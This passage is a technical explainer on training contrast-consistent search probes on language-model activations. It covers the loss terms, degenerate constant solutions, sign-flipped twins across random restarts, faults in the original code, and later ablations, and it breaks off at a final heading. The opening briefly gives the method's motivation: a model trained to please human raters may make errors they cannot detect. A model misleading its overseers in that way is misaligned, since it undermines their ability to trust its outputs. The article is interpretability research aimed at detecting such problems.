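# Degenerate solutions and random restarts in training contrast-consistent search probes

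## What a CCS probe is and how the original method trains it

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. The training uses no labels marking which statements are true. It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model that imitates human writing may repeat human mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. CCS bypasses the model's output by working on activations, and it does not inherit labellers' errors because it needs no labels.

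Training starts from random numbers, so training the same classifier twice on the same data can produce two different classifiers, some of which may be useless. The loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, can be low for a classifier that has picked up something other than truth, and it also has uninformative solutions. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by training ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. Judging that rule requires knowing what the loss measures and which parts of a trained classifier it constrains.

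### From one question to two vectors

The first step is to answer a question both ways. In one of the paper's examples, the question "Are cats mammals?" gives the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair, written x+ and x−. The method uses only the fact that one of them is true and the other false. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work. A contrast pair about a film review can end in "positive" and "negative", and one about the topic of a news story can end in "choice 1" and "choice 2".

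The language model then splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. CCS uses the last token's activation, by default from the last layer. In the original set-up, the answer comes at the end of the text, so the last token is part of the answer and follows the whole question. CCS doesn't change the language model's weights.

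Some models have an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, so the experimenter must choose which one's activations to use. Burns and colleagues evaluated both and used whichever generally gave the lower loss, which was the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. They therefore used low loss to choose activations as well as to choose among runs.

### Why the method centres the two sets separately

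In each pair, one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average vector of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's vector. They do the same separately for the "No" texts.

A toy case shows what goes wrong without this step. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 if the answer word is "Yes" and −5 if it is "No", and the second is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. The data also include a second question from the paper, "Is 22+59=237?", whose answer is no.

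| Text | Raw activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

On the raw activations, a classifier that uses only the first number can give every "Yes" text a probability of 0.993 and every "No" text a probability of 0.007. The two probabilities in each pair add up to 1 and are close to 0 or 1, which is all that the training rewards, but the classifier picks "Yes" as the answer to every question. Centring sets the first number to zero for every text, which leaves only the information about truth in this toy case.

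The truth signal remains after centring because the toy data contain one question with each answer. If the answer to nine questions in ten were "Yes", the average second number of the "Yes" texts would be 0.8. Subtracting it would leave the true "Yes" texts at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8, so nine pairs in ten would keep only a fifth of their signal. If the answer were always "Yes", centring would remove the truth signal along with the answer word. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets, but someone with only unlabelled questions cannot check the balance. The forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* disputes the claim that the method is unsupervised on the grounds that all the original experiments used balanced training sets, and its own experiments show that imbalance can make CCS fail.

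From here on, x+ and x− stand for the centred activations of the two texts.

### The probe and its two loss terms

The classifier, which the literature calls a probe, is about as simple as a classifier can be:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is a vector with as many numbers as the activation, θ·x is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and b is a single number called the bias. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues interpret the result as the probability that the text is true. Suppose b is zero and, for the cat question, θ·x+ is 0.8 and θ·x− is −0.4. Then p+, the probability for the "Yes" text, is 0.69, and p− is 0.40.

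Training adjusts θ and b to make two losses small. The consistency loss is (p+ + p− − 1)², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. For the cat pair it is (0.69 + 0.40 − 1)², or about 0.008. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every text would also make this loss zero, so the method adds a confidence loss, min(p+, p−)², which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. For the cat pair it is 0.40², or about 0.16. The confidence loss isn't enough on its own either, because a probe that assigns zero to every text would make it zero. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as an expression of the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

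The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs. For the cat pair, the sum is about 0.169. The answer-word classifier from the toy case would reach 0.00004 if applied to raw activations. Neither term refers to truth, so the centring step has to remove the difference between the answer words before the loss is computed.

### From two probabilities to one answer

A trained probe gives two estimates of whether the answer to a question is "Yes". One is p+, and the other is 1 − p−. They need not agree exactly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

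p̃ = ½ (p+ + 1 − p−)

The predicted answer is "Yes" if p̃ exceeds 0.5. For the cat question, p̃ is ½ (0.69 + 0.60), or 0.64, so the predicted answer is "Yes".

This rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p+ is larger than p−. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so p+ is larger than p− exactly when θ·x+ + b is larger than θ·x− + b. The bias is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves the condition

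θ·(x+ − x−) > 0

The vector x+ − x− is the displacement of the pair. The answer depends only on the sign of the displacement's projection onto θ. The bias does not affect the answer, and neither does the length of θ, because multiplying θ by a positive number does not change the sign. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, a recent reanalysis of CCS, Schouten and Bloem (2025) likewise note that the magnitude of θ is unimportant to the probe's accuracy, and they omit the bias.

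The loss, on the other hand, depends heavily on both. Here is the cat pair again with three probes that all point in the same direction:

| Probe | p+ | p− | p̃ | Answer | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, with b = 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.169 |
| 10θ, with b = 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0006 |
| θ, with b = 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.52 | Yes | 1.69 |

The second probe's loss is more than 250 times lower than the first's, but the two probes would give the same answer to every question. The third assigns a probability close to 1 to both "cats are mammals" and its denial, and still gives the right answer. Two runs can therefore differ greatly in loss and make identical predictions. The predictions can change only if the direction of θ changes. Reversing θ turns every "Yes" into a "No", and the loss does not determine which of the two directions training finds.

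### The training recipe

Burns and colleagues give enough detail in their paper's appendix to repeat the training. They store the bias as part of θ by appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to each activation vector. They start from a random θ of length one and minimize the CCS loss with AdamW, a standard gradient-descent optimizer. Training runs for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the training pairs, at a learning rate (step size) of 0.01, which they chose because it consistently reached low loss. Each training set combines all the prompts, or question templates, for one dataset, and they centre the activations separately for each prompt.

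The original method repeats the whole procedure ten times from new random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest loss. Each repetition is called a random restart, and a run's seed is the number that determines its random starting values. Ten runs take little compute, since each one fits only a single vector to activations that the language model has already computed. Choosing the run with the lowest loss needs no labels, which makes the rule attractive for an unsupervised method.

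Two further details matter for reproducing the restarts. The first is that the bias is part of the random starting vector, which *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of faults in the published code, calls "weird". The bias should still start near zero in every run, because a typical coordinate is around 0.03 in size in a vector of length one with about a thousand coordinates. The second detail is weight decay, which steadily pulls the probe's parameters towards zero. The forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which re-ran the original experiments with ten seeds, reports that training used AdamW's default weight decay of 0.01, and that without it the loss on test questions became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. As the table above shows, a longer θ can lower the loss without improving any answer, and weight decay is the only part of the recipe that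 limits its length.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-no questions. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for COPA, a small dataset on cause and effect, from which they drew 500. They used 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing. Each dataset had 8 to 13 prompts.

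"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" mainly compares CCS with zero-shot answering, which takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability when asked the question. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question, so the paper also tests a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until the predictions split evenly between the two answers. As a ceiling, it uses a logistic regression trained on the same activations with the correct labels.

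| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The means cover five of the six models, leaving out T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. All six models date from 2022 or earlier. CCS reached 82.1% accuracy on UnifiedQA but only 61.7% on GPT-J, and on RoBERTa it did slightly worse than calibrated zero-shot answering. Its mean accuracy was 12.5 points below the supervised ceiling, so the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that a supervised linear probe could extract but CCS did not.

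The last column shows how much accuracy varied from one prompt to another. Burns and colleagues computed this deviation for each model and dataset, then averaged it over the datasets. The 3.2 for CCS therefore measures sensitivity to wording, not to the seed. Every accuracy in the table comes from one run selected out of ten, so the small deviation is not evidence that CCS training is stable.

The reported accuracies are also best-sign accuracies, meaning that each is the better of the two scores a probe gets against the test labels when one side or the other is taken to mean "true". Both are scored because the loss doesn't determine which side means "true".

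### Faults in the first code release

The first release came in two parts, a GitHub repository and a zip file linked from its readme. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* warns that both "contain major bugs". The zip file held the code that Burns and Ye used for their experiments, so a fault in the repository alone says little about the published numbers, though it matters to anyone who started from the repository. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* sorts the faults by where they occur. Four of those in the repository bear on training and restarts:

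- The linear probe lacks its sigmoid. Its output is then the bare score θ·x + b, which can be any number. The two loss terms still work as formulas, but they now pull the lower score of each pair towards 0 and the higher one towards 1, so a longer θ no longer lowers the loss indefinitely. Such a probe minimizes a different function from the one in the paper, and its losses are not comparable with published ones.
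- The line that creates a fresh probe for each restart reads `self.probe = self.initialize_probe()`, and the correction drops the assignment. That suggests a function which sets the probe itself and returns nothing, in which case the faulty line would replace the new probe with an empty value, and the restarts could not run at all.
- An indentation was missing in the training loop. In Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats. The list marks this fault as fixed.
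- The code does not normalize the variance of the activations by default. The list adds that this "matters a lot" with even slight regularization, and AdamW's weight decay is regularization. If the activations are small, θ has to be long to produce confident probabilities, and weight decay penalizes exactly that.

One fault in the zip file's code affects only GPT-J. The code appended a space and an end-of-text token to each input when it should have appended nothing, so the last token was no longer the answer. This could matter for GPT-J, because *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* found that the accuracy of CCS on the model's last layer sometimes dropped when other text followed the answer. It is unclear whether the extra token contributed to GPT-J's low score in the paper.

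The list also includes two criticisms that it does not tie to either part of the release. First, the code's scale normalization adjusts the length of whole vectors, whereas according to the list the paper describes adjusting each coordinate. (The current wording of the paper's appendix also describes dividing by an average length, so this complaint may apply to an earlier version.) Second, and more seriously, the code normalizes the activations before splitting them into training and test sets, so the averages it subtracts from the training vectors include the test questions. No labels leak, and with 1,000 questions the averages probably shift very little, but the test accuracy is not strictly a result on unseen data. In a reply to the re-run, one of the method's originators argued that the split matters less in general because CCS needs no labels, so one can always add the questions of interest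 to the training data. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way of clustering a fixed set of questions, but a weaker one for a probe that is supposed to work on questions that arrive later.

Someone training a probe today has little reason to start with the 2022 code. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that contains both the original method and a revised one. The revised method replaces the Adam optimizer with L-BFGS, which uses approximate curvature information and trains faster.

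## Collapse to constant outputs, and how to recognize it

The simplest way for a CCS run to fail is to produce a probe that gives every text the same probability. Because p+ then equals p− in every pair, the averaged answer p̃ is always exactly 0.5, whatever that probability is, so the probe can't be used to answer any questions.

### Which constants each loss allows

If every output is p, the consistency loss is (2p − 1)² and the confidence loss is p². The first is zero at p = 0.5 and the second at p = 0, but no constant makes their sum zero:

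(2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

This expression is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20.

| Constant output | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | CCS loss | CCS loss with the symmetric confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column uses a later version of the confidence loss, which squares the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. This version is symmetric between true and false, so 0.4 and 0.6 tie for the lowest total loss of any constant output.

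*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives the same value, 0.20, for the original loss in a footnote. The formula there has a misprint (2p² should be 2p), but the result is right. The post uses 0.20 as a benchmark because a probe with a higher loss does worse on the method's own measure than one that ignores its input.

A constant probe trained on the full CCS loss would settle at an output of 0.4, because moving both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the consistency term by 0.04 but lowers the confidence term by 0.09. The confidence term is usually described, including by the research group EleutherAI, as preventing the solution in which both probabilities are 0.5. That is true but a little misleading, since someone who checks for collapse by looking for outputs of exactly 0.5 could miss it.

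The constant also depends on the bias. With θ at zero, a probe needs a bias of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, to output 0.4, so a probe without a bias can't do this. On centred data, the projections θ·x+ average to zero over the training set, so the only constant a bias-free probe can output there is σ(0) = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25.

### Why training moves away from the constant

A good probe can have a loss close to zero, far below the constant's 0.20, but this doesn't show that training will get from the constant to a good probe. Gradient descent could get trapped at the constant if it were a local minimum, with the loss rising in every direction around it. A short derivation from the loss formula, not backed by an experiment, shows that it isn't one.

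Take the best constant, p = 0.4, and let θ be very small instead of zero. Write u+ for θ·x+ and u− for θ·x−. The slope of the sigmoid at an output of p is p(1 − p), here 0.24, so p+ is approximately 0.4 + 0.24u+ and p− is approximately 0.4 + 0.24u−. To first order, that is, ignoring squares of small numbers, the two terms for one pair become:

consistency ≈ 0.04 − 0.096(u+ + u−)

confidence ≈ 0.16 + 0.192 min(u+, u−)

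The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them. The confidence term is therefore 0.16 + 0.096(u+ + u−) − 0.096|u+ − u−|. When the two terms are added, the parts that contain u+ + u− cancel. Averaging over all pairs leaves

L ≈ 0.20 − 0.096 · mean |θ·(x+ − x−)|

The formula closely matches the exact loss for the cat pair from the worked example. The pair's projections were 0.8 and −0.4, so shrinking θ tenfold gives 0.08 and −0.04. With the bias at −0.41, the exact loss is 0.1886, and the formula gives 0.20 − 0.096 × 0.12, or 0.1885.

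So the loss falls as soon as θ has any component along which the two texts of a pair differ. The constant is not a local minimum, and weight decay doesn't make it one, because the gradient of the weight decay term shrinks in proportion to θ while the slope of the loss stays the same. The constant 0.5 isn't a local minimum either, since for a bias-free probe on centred data the same calculation gives a loss of 0.25 − 0.125 · mean |θ·(x+ − x−)|.

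This formula has no term for truth. Among vectors of a given length, the one along which the displacements are largest on average lowers the loss fastest. That direction may encode truth or anything else that differs strongly between the two texts of a pair.

### Starting at exactly zero

The one exception is θ = 0. Moving from there in either direction along a vector lowers the loss, so the loss has a sharp peak along every such line, and its derivative doesn't exist at that point. The peak arises because the confidence term takes the minimum of p+ and p−, which are equal in every pair at θ = 0.

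Software has to return some gradient anyway. According to its documentation, the machine-learning library PyTorch handles such points in a locally concave function, such as the minimum, by using the shortest super-gradient (a super-gradient is the slope of a plane that touches the function from above). According to the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, the super-gradients for two tied inputs lie between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shortest is (0.5, 0.5). Each tied input therefore gets half of the gradient.

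For CCS, this choice makes the gradient with respect to θ zero. At p = 0.4, the confidence term contributes 0.096(x+ + x−) for each pair, and the consistency term contributes the same vector with a minus sign. At other constants the two terms don't cancel for each pair, but the centred x+ and the centred x− each average to zero over the training set, so the total gradient is still zero and only the bias changes. In exact arithmetic, a run that starts with both θ and b at zero would move from an output of 0.5 to 0.4 and stay there, even though the loss decreases in directions all around that point.

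According to another thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, the library's min and max functions that also return the position of the extreme value send the whole gradient to one of the tied elements, while those that return only the value split it between them. Sending it to one element wouldn't help the run on centred data if the function picked the same side in every pair, because the x+ vectors average to zero on their own.

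In practice, a probe started at zero can probably escape. Rounding errors leave a tiny gradient, which optimizers of the Adam family scale up. Centring the data before splitting it into training and test sets, as the first code release did, also leaves the training averages slightly off zero. Starting at zero is still a bad choice here, although it is common and harmless in supervised logistic regression. A probe needs some direction in which to leave the peak at zero, and the original recipe supplies one by starting from a random vector of length one.

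### Two routes to collapse, and a test of the usual account

If the confidence term only served to block the 0.5 solution, blocking that solution another way should make the term unnecessary. Schouten and Bloem tested this on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 language model, using bias-free probes, the symmetric confidence loss and 30 random seeds.

A bias-free probe outputs 0.5 for every training text exactly when θ·x is zero for all of them. Schouten and Bloem note that this can happen in two ways, one of which is that θ has length zero. They rule out that case by allowing only vectors of length one.

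The second is that θ has a normal length but lies in the null space of the data, the directions along which none of the training activations vary. The null space is large when there are few examples. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and 600 questions under a single prompt give 1,200 vectors, which leaves at least 2,896 independent directions along which the training data don't vary. This can be fixed by computing a singular value decomposition of the training activations, a factorization that separates the directions along which the data vary from the rest, and training the probe only on the directions that vary.

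The second kind of collapse holds only for the training texts. If a new question's activation has a component in the supposed null space, the probe will give it an output other than 0.5 that has no basis in the training data.

Schouten and Bloem chose five datasets on which ordinary CCS had worked well and removed one loss term at a time. The entries below are mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations.

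| Training objective | Comparisons | Spanish–English translation | Cities | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CCS | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 | 87 ± 0 |
| Confidence only | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 8 | 98 ± 4 | 94 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 |
| Consistency only | 66 ± 11 | 64 ± 13 | 70 ± 14 | 67 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |
| Consistency only, length fixed at one | 62 ± 9 | 66 ± 12 | 72 ± 13 | 65 ± 11 | 61 ± 7 |
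| Consistency only, null space removed | 65 ± 11 | 65 ± 14 | 77 ± 14 | 72 ± 13 | 63 ± 9 |
| Consistency only, both remedies | 59 ± 7 | 74 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 | 64 ± 9 | 58 ± 7 |
| Full CCS, both remedies | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 87 ± 1 |

Without the confidence term, accuracy falls to between 60% and 70%, and the two remedies don't restore it. Together they make exact collapse impossible, but accuracy is lower with both than with neither on four of the five datasets. Dropping the consistency term does much less damage, although results on three datasets start to vary noticeably between seeds.

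Even an accuracy of 60% to 70% may be little evidence of what the consistency term contributes. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that untrained probes averaged 75% best-sign accuracy on some easy datasets. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training on the consistency term alone leaves a probe about as accurate as its random starting vector.

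In the last row, ruling out exact collapse changed no mean by more than one point, so collapse can't have been a noticeable source of error for ordinary CCS on these datasets. But these were the datasets where CCS already succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether collapse contributes to the failures on harder data.

### How the confidence term changes the direction

The remedies fail because a direction can satisfy the consistency loss as long as the activations vary very little along it, even if they aren't constant. For example, both texts of a pair might have a projection of 0.01 along one unit vector, so the probe doesn't distinguish between them at all. Along another unit vector, their projections might be 2 and −1.5, a clear but slightly uneven contrast.

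| Direction | p+ | p− | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no variation | 0.5025 | 0.5025 | 0.00003 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| Clear contrast | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.0040 | 0.0333 | 0.0373 |

The nearly dead direction scores more than a hundred times better on consistency alone. Neither remedy excludes it, since it has length one and isn't in the null space, but the confidence term reverses the ranking.

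Schouten and Bloem conclude that the main work of the confidence term is to steer the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. With θ held at a fixed length, the only way to push the outputs towards 0 or 1 is to turn θ so that the projections become larger. To check this, they compared trained probes with the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. They measured the share of θ that lies in the space spanned by the first K components:

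λᴷ(θ) = ‖V_K θ‖ / ‖θ‖

The rows of V_K are the first K components. A value of 1 means that θ lies entirely within the space they span, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to that space. On the IMDB film reviews, averaged over 30 seeds, probes trained on consistency alone were almost perpendicular to the space of the top components, and full CCS probes were less so. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of this model's activations, would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016, so training on confidence alone pulls probes very strongly toward that component.

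Schouten and Bloem give two reasons why high-variance directions should classify well. First, the two texts in a contrast pair differ in little besides the answer, so the feature that separates them is often among the largest sources of variation, especially at the answer token. Second, consistency is informative only relative to variance. A small value of θ·(x+ + x−) shows that the two projections have opposite signs and cancel only if each is large, since tiny projections have a small sum whatever the probe has found. The confidence term makes tiny projections less likely, but crudely, because it prefers high variance even when the feature of interest is less prominent. Schouten and Bloem go on to optimize consistency relative to variance directly, by solving an eigenproblem.

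Their finding carries over to the original loss only with a qualification, which is again a derivation. Their symmetric term is small whenever any of the projections is large, so unlike the original term, it can't distinguish a feature that the two texts share from one on which they differ. Suppose the texts share a feature, and both projections are 2 for half of the pairs and −2 for the other half. Both outputs are then 0.88 for the first half and 0.12 for the second.

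| Feature along θ | Original confidence loss | Symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared (projections 2 and 2, or −2 and −2) | 0.395 | 0.014 |
| Contrastive (projections 2 and −2, or −2 and 2) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| θ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a bias-free probe on centred data, the original confidence term penalizes the shared feature and favours the contrastive one, even without the consistency term. It favours high variance in the displacements, which agrees with the formula for small θ. The symmetric term does not favour either feature, so the probe finds the contrastive one only with the help of the consistency term or favourable data. Favourable data presumably explains much of the symmetric term's 81% to 100% in the ablation.

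The probes that did well with confidence alone also had no bias. With a free bias, the confidence term alone has the trivial solution that Burns and colleagues warned of, in which an ever more negative bias pushes every output towards zero, whichever version of the term is used. The good results for confidence alone therefore don't show that the original probe would work without the consistency term.

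Full CCS does not simply follow the direction of largest variance either. In some cases, training found a less prominent direction that classified accurately. Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on the full stop that ends each text instead of on the answer. For the cities dataset, whose statements place a city in a country, the top principal component of the displacements at that token classifies with only 51% accuracy and the second with 97%, while the median CCS probe had 98%. On the comparisons and Amazon datasets, the top component does little better than chance at the same token (56% and 53%), while the median CCS probe scored 92% and 93%.

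### A short θ is not a collapse

Outputs near 0.5 don't prove that a probe is useless, because the length of θ doesn't affect its answers. If the θ used for the cat pair is a hundred times shorter, the projections become 0.008 and −0.004. The outputs are then 0.502 and 0.499, and the loss is 0.249, close to the 0.25 of a probe with θ = 0. The probe still answers "Yes", and multiplying θ by a few hundred restores its confidence.

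Stopping training early, strong weight decay, or small activations can leave θ too short to produce confident outputs. Weight decay at the original settings is too weak to do this alone. At each step, AdamW multiplies the parameters by one minus the product of learning rate and weight decay, here 1 − 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9999. If each of the 1,000 epochs is a single step, weight decay by itself shrinks θ to about 90% of its initial length.

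Conversely, a high loss doesn't always mean that a probe has collapsed. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured the loss on held-out questions and found that it was sometimes above 0.20, the value for the best constant. These probes had overfitted the training pairs, and often confidently rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. A pair with outputs of 0.99 and 0.95 has a loss of 1.79, so if 12% of the pairs were like that and the rest were perfect, the average loss would be 0.21. The probe can still answer such a pair correctly, and the post found that test accuracy stayed high.

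These pairs also produce a cluster of averaged answers p̃ around 0.5, which looks much like a partial collapse in a histogram. Burns and colleagues' histogram of p̃ for the COPA dataset has no such cluster, but it shows the training data. The cluster appeared when the post repeated the plot with the test questions. A plot of p̃ alone can't show whether a value of 0.5 comes from two outputs near 0.5 or from two outputs near 1.

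### The check

Researchers can check for collapse by computing the projection of the displacement, θ·(x+ − x−), for every pair. The projection leaves out the bias and the sigmoid, so it remains informative even when a large bias pushes both outputs so close to 1 that floating-point rounding makes them equal.

A constant probe's pre-sigmoid output has zero spread, measured for example by the standard deviation over the pairs. A small spread can mean either that θ is short or that it points along a direction in which the pairs hardly differ. Dividing the spread by the length of θ gives a value of ordinary size in the first case and a small value in the second. What counts as ordinary depends on the model and the layer, so the natural reference is the same calculation for a few hundred random unit vectors. This check is worth running on held-out pairs as well as the training pairs, because a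 vector in the null space of the training data has zero spread only on the training texts.

The next step is to compute how often the sign gives the right answer, which takes only a few labels. The score will usually be the best-sign accuracy, which is above 50% even for pure guessing. With 50 labelled pairs, guessing gives about 56% on average. An untrained random probe on the same data is a stricter and fairer baseline.

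| Condition | Typical loss | Spread of θ·(x+ − x−) | Spread divided by the length of θ | Accuracy of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.20 with a bias, 0.25 without | Zero | Undefined | None, since every pair is a tie |
| θ in a dead or nearly dead direction | Close to the same values on training pairs | Close to zero | Close to zero | About that of an untrained probe, or lower |
| θ short but well aimed | Slightly below the same values | Small | Ordinary or large | Can be high |
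| Overconfident, inconsistent probe | Can exceed 0.20 on new questions | Large | Ordinary or large | Can be high |

In the third case, lengthening θ or training for longer fixes the problem, while a restart would discard a good direction. The first two cases need a new starting point. In the second, removing the null space before training also helps if the direction lies entirely within it. A normal spread with poor sign accuracy is a different problem, because the probe separates the texts of each pair by something other than truth.

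## When the probe calls true statements false

A probe can also separate true texts from false ones almost perfectly and still get nearly every answer wrong, by labeling true texts as false and vice versa. The CCS loss doesn't rule this out, because reversing all of a probe's answers barely changes the loss if the probe is confident and consistent.

### The flipped twin

Replacing θ and b with −θ and −b produces the twin. The score θ·x + b changes sign, and because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), every probability p becomes 1 − p. The consistency loss stays the same:

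((1 − p+) + (1 − p−) − 1)² = (1 − p+ − p−)² = (p+ + p− − 1)²

The twin's averaged answer is 1 − p̃ instead of p̃, so every "Yes" becomes a "No". For the cat pair from the worked example, p+ falls from 0.69 to 0.31 and p− rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the twin classifies the claim that cats are mammals as false.

Flipping the probe's outputs does change the original confidence loss, which squares the smaller of the two probabilities. After the flip, the smaller probability is 1 minus the larger of the old ones. The probe and its flipped version therefore have the same confidence loss only if p+ and p− add up to one.

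| Outputs (p+, p−) | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Original CCS loss | CCS loss with the symmetric confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Twin: (0.1, 0.7) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat pair: (0.69, 0.40) | 0.008 | 0.161 | 0.169 | 0.104 |
| Twin: (0.31, 0.60) | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
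| Twin: (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the cat pair, the original loss favours the wrong answer.

### Why the preference has nothing to do with truth

Subtracting the twin's loss from the probe's loss for one pair, and factoring the difference of two squares, gives

(p+ + p− − 1) · (1 − |p+ − p−|)

The second factor is never negative, so the original loss is lower for whichever twin has outputs that add up to less than one. Swapping p+ and p− changes neither factor, so which twin has the lower loss can't depend on which of the two texts is true. If the right answer is "Yes", outputs of (0.7, 0.1) are correct and have a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for their wrong twin, (0.3, 0.9). Outputs of (0.9, 0.3) are also correct, but they have a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for their wrong twin.

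The preference often has little effect on the sign, because a probe can lower its outputs by changing its bias instead of reversing θ. Suppose the two projections in a pair are 2 and −2, so they sum to zero.

| Probe | p+ | p− | Answer | Original CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, with b = 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | Yes | 0.0142 |
| θ, with b = −0.2 | 0.858 | 0.100 | Yes | 0.0117 |
| −θ, with b = 0.2 | 0.142 | 0.900 | No | 0.0219 |
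| −θ, with b = −0.2 | 0.100 | 0.858 | No | 0.0117 |

When the projections of the two texts in a pair cancel exactly, reversing θ and keeping the bias swaps p+ and p−, which leaves the loss unchanged. Both directions can therefore reach the same low loss with a slightly negative bias. Real projections don't cancel exactly, so one direction may have a somewhat lower loss, but the difference depends on what the two texts have in common, not on which one is true.

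Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attribute the preference to a "quirk" in the formula, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They see no reason to want this downward bias. In all their experiments, they instead use the symmetric confidence loss, which is the square of the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−.

Flipping the probe only reorders these four numbers, so the twins always have exactly the same loss. In effect, each pair gets the lower of the two losses that the original formula would give the twins. The correction removes an arbitrary preference between the twins, but it doesn't help to find the right sign.

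### What happens across restarts

With the symmetric loss, each run is equally likely to end up with either sign, because a random starting vector is as likely as its opposite, and two runs that start from opposite vectors stay opposite throughout training. They stay opposite because the gradient at (−θ, −b) is exactly the opposite of the gradient at (θ, b), and AdamW's steps and weight decay also reverse. With the original loss, the odds are only roughly even, because the symmetry is exact only if the projections in each pair cancel.

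Ten independent restarts would all get the same sign only about once in 500 times. If this happens repeatedly, the code probably starts every run from similar values or has already chosen the sign somewhere.

Burns and colleagues report that CCS is about 94% accurate on Amazon reviews with the DeBERTa model. The same probe with its labels swapped would score 6%. If many restarts all found this classifier, but with the labels swapped about half the time, their raw accuracies would average about 50% with a standard deviation of 44 points. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the method is very unstable and no better than guessing.

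The same problem affects the probes' directions. Two runs that find the same direction with opposite signs have a cosine similarity of −1, and their average is the zero vector. If seven of ten otherwise identical runs have one sign and three have the other, the average is only 0.4 times as long as each vector. Averaging the probabilities p̃ over runs with mixed signs pulls them towards 0.5, which looks like a collapse to constant outputs in a histogram.

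To fix this, the experimenter first aligns the runs by picking one as a reference and flipping every run whose answers differ from the reference's on more than half of the questions. Flipping must reverse both θ and the bias, or the run's loss will change. Alignment needs no labels because it only matches the runs to each other, and a single decision then sets the sign for all of them. The absolute value of the cosine similarity is enough for comparing directions alone.

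### What the best-sign rule adds to accuracy

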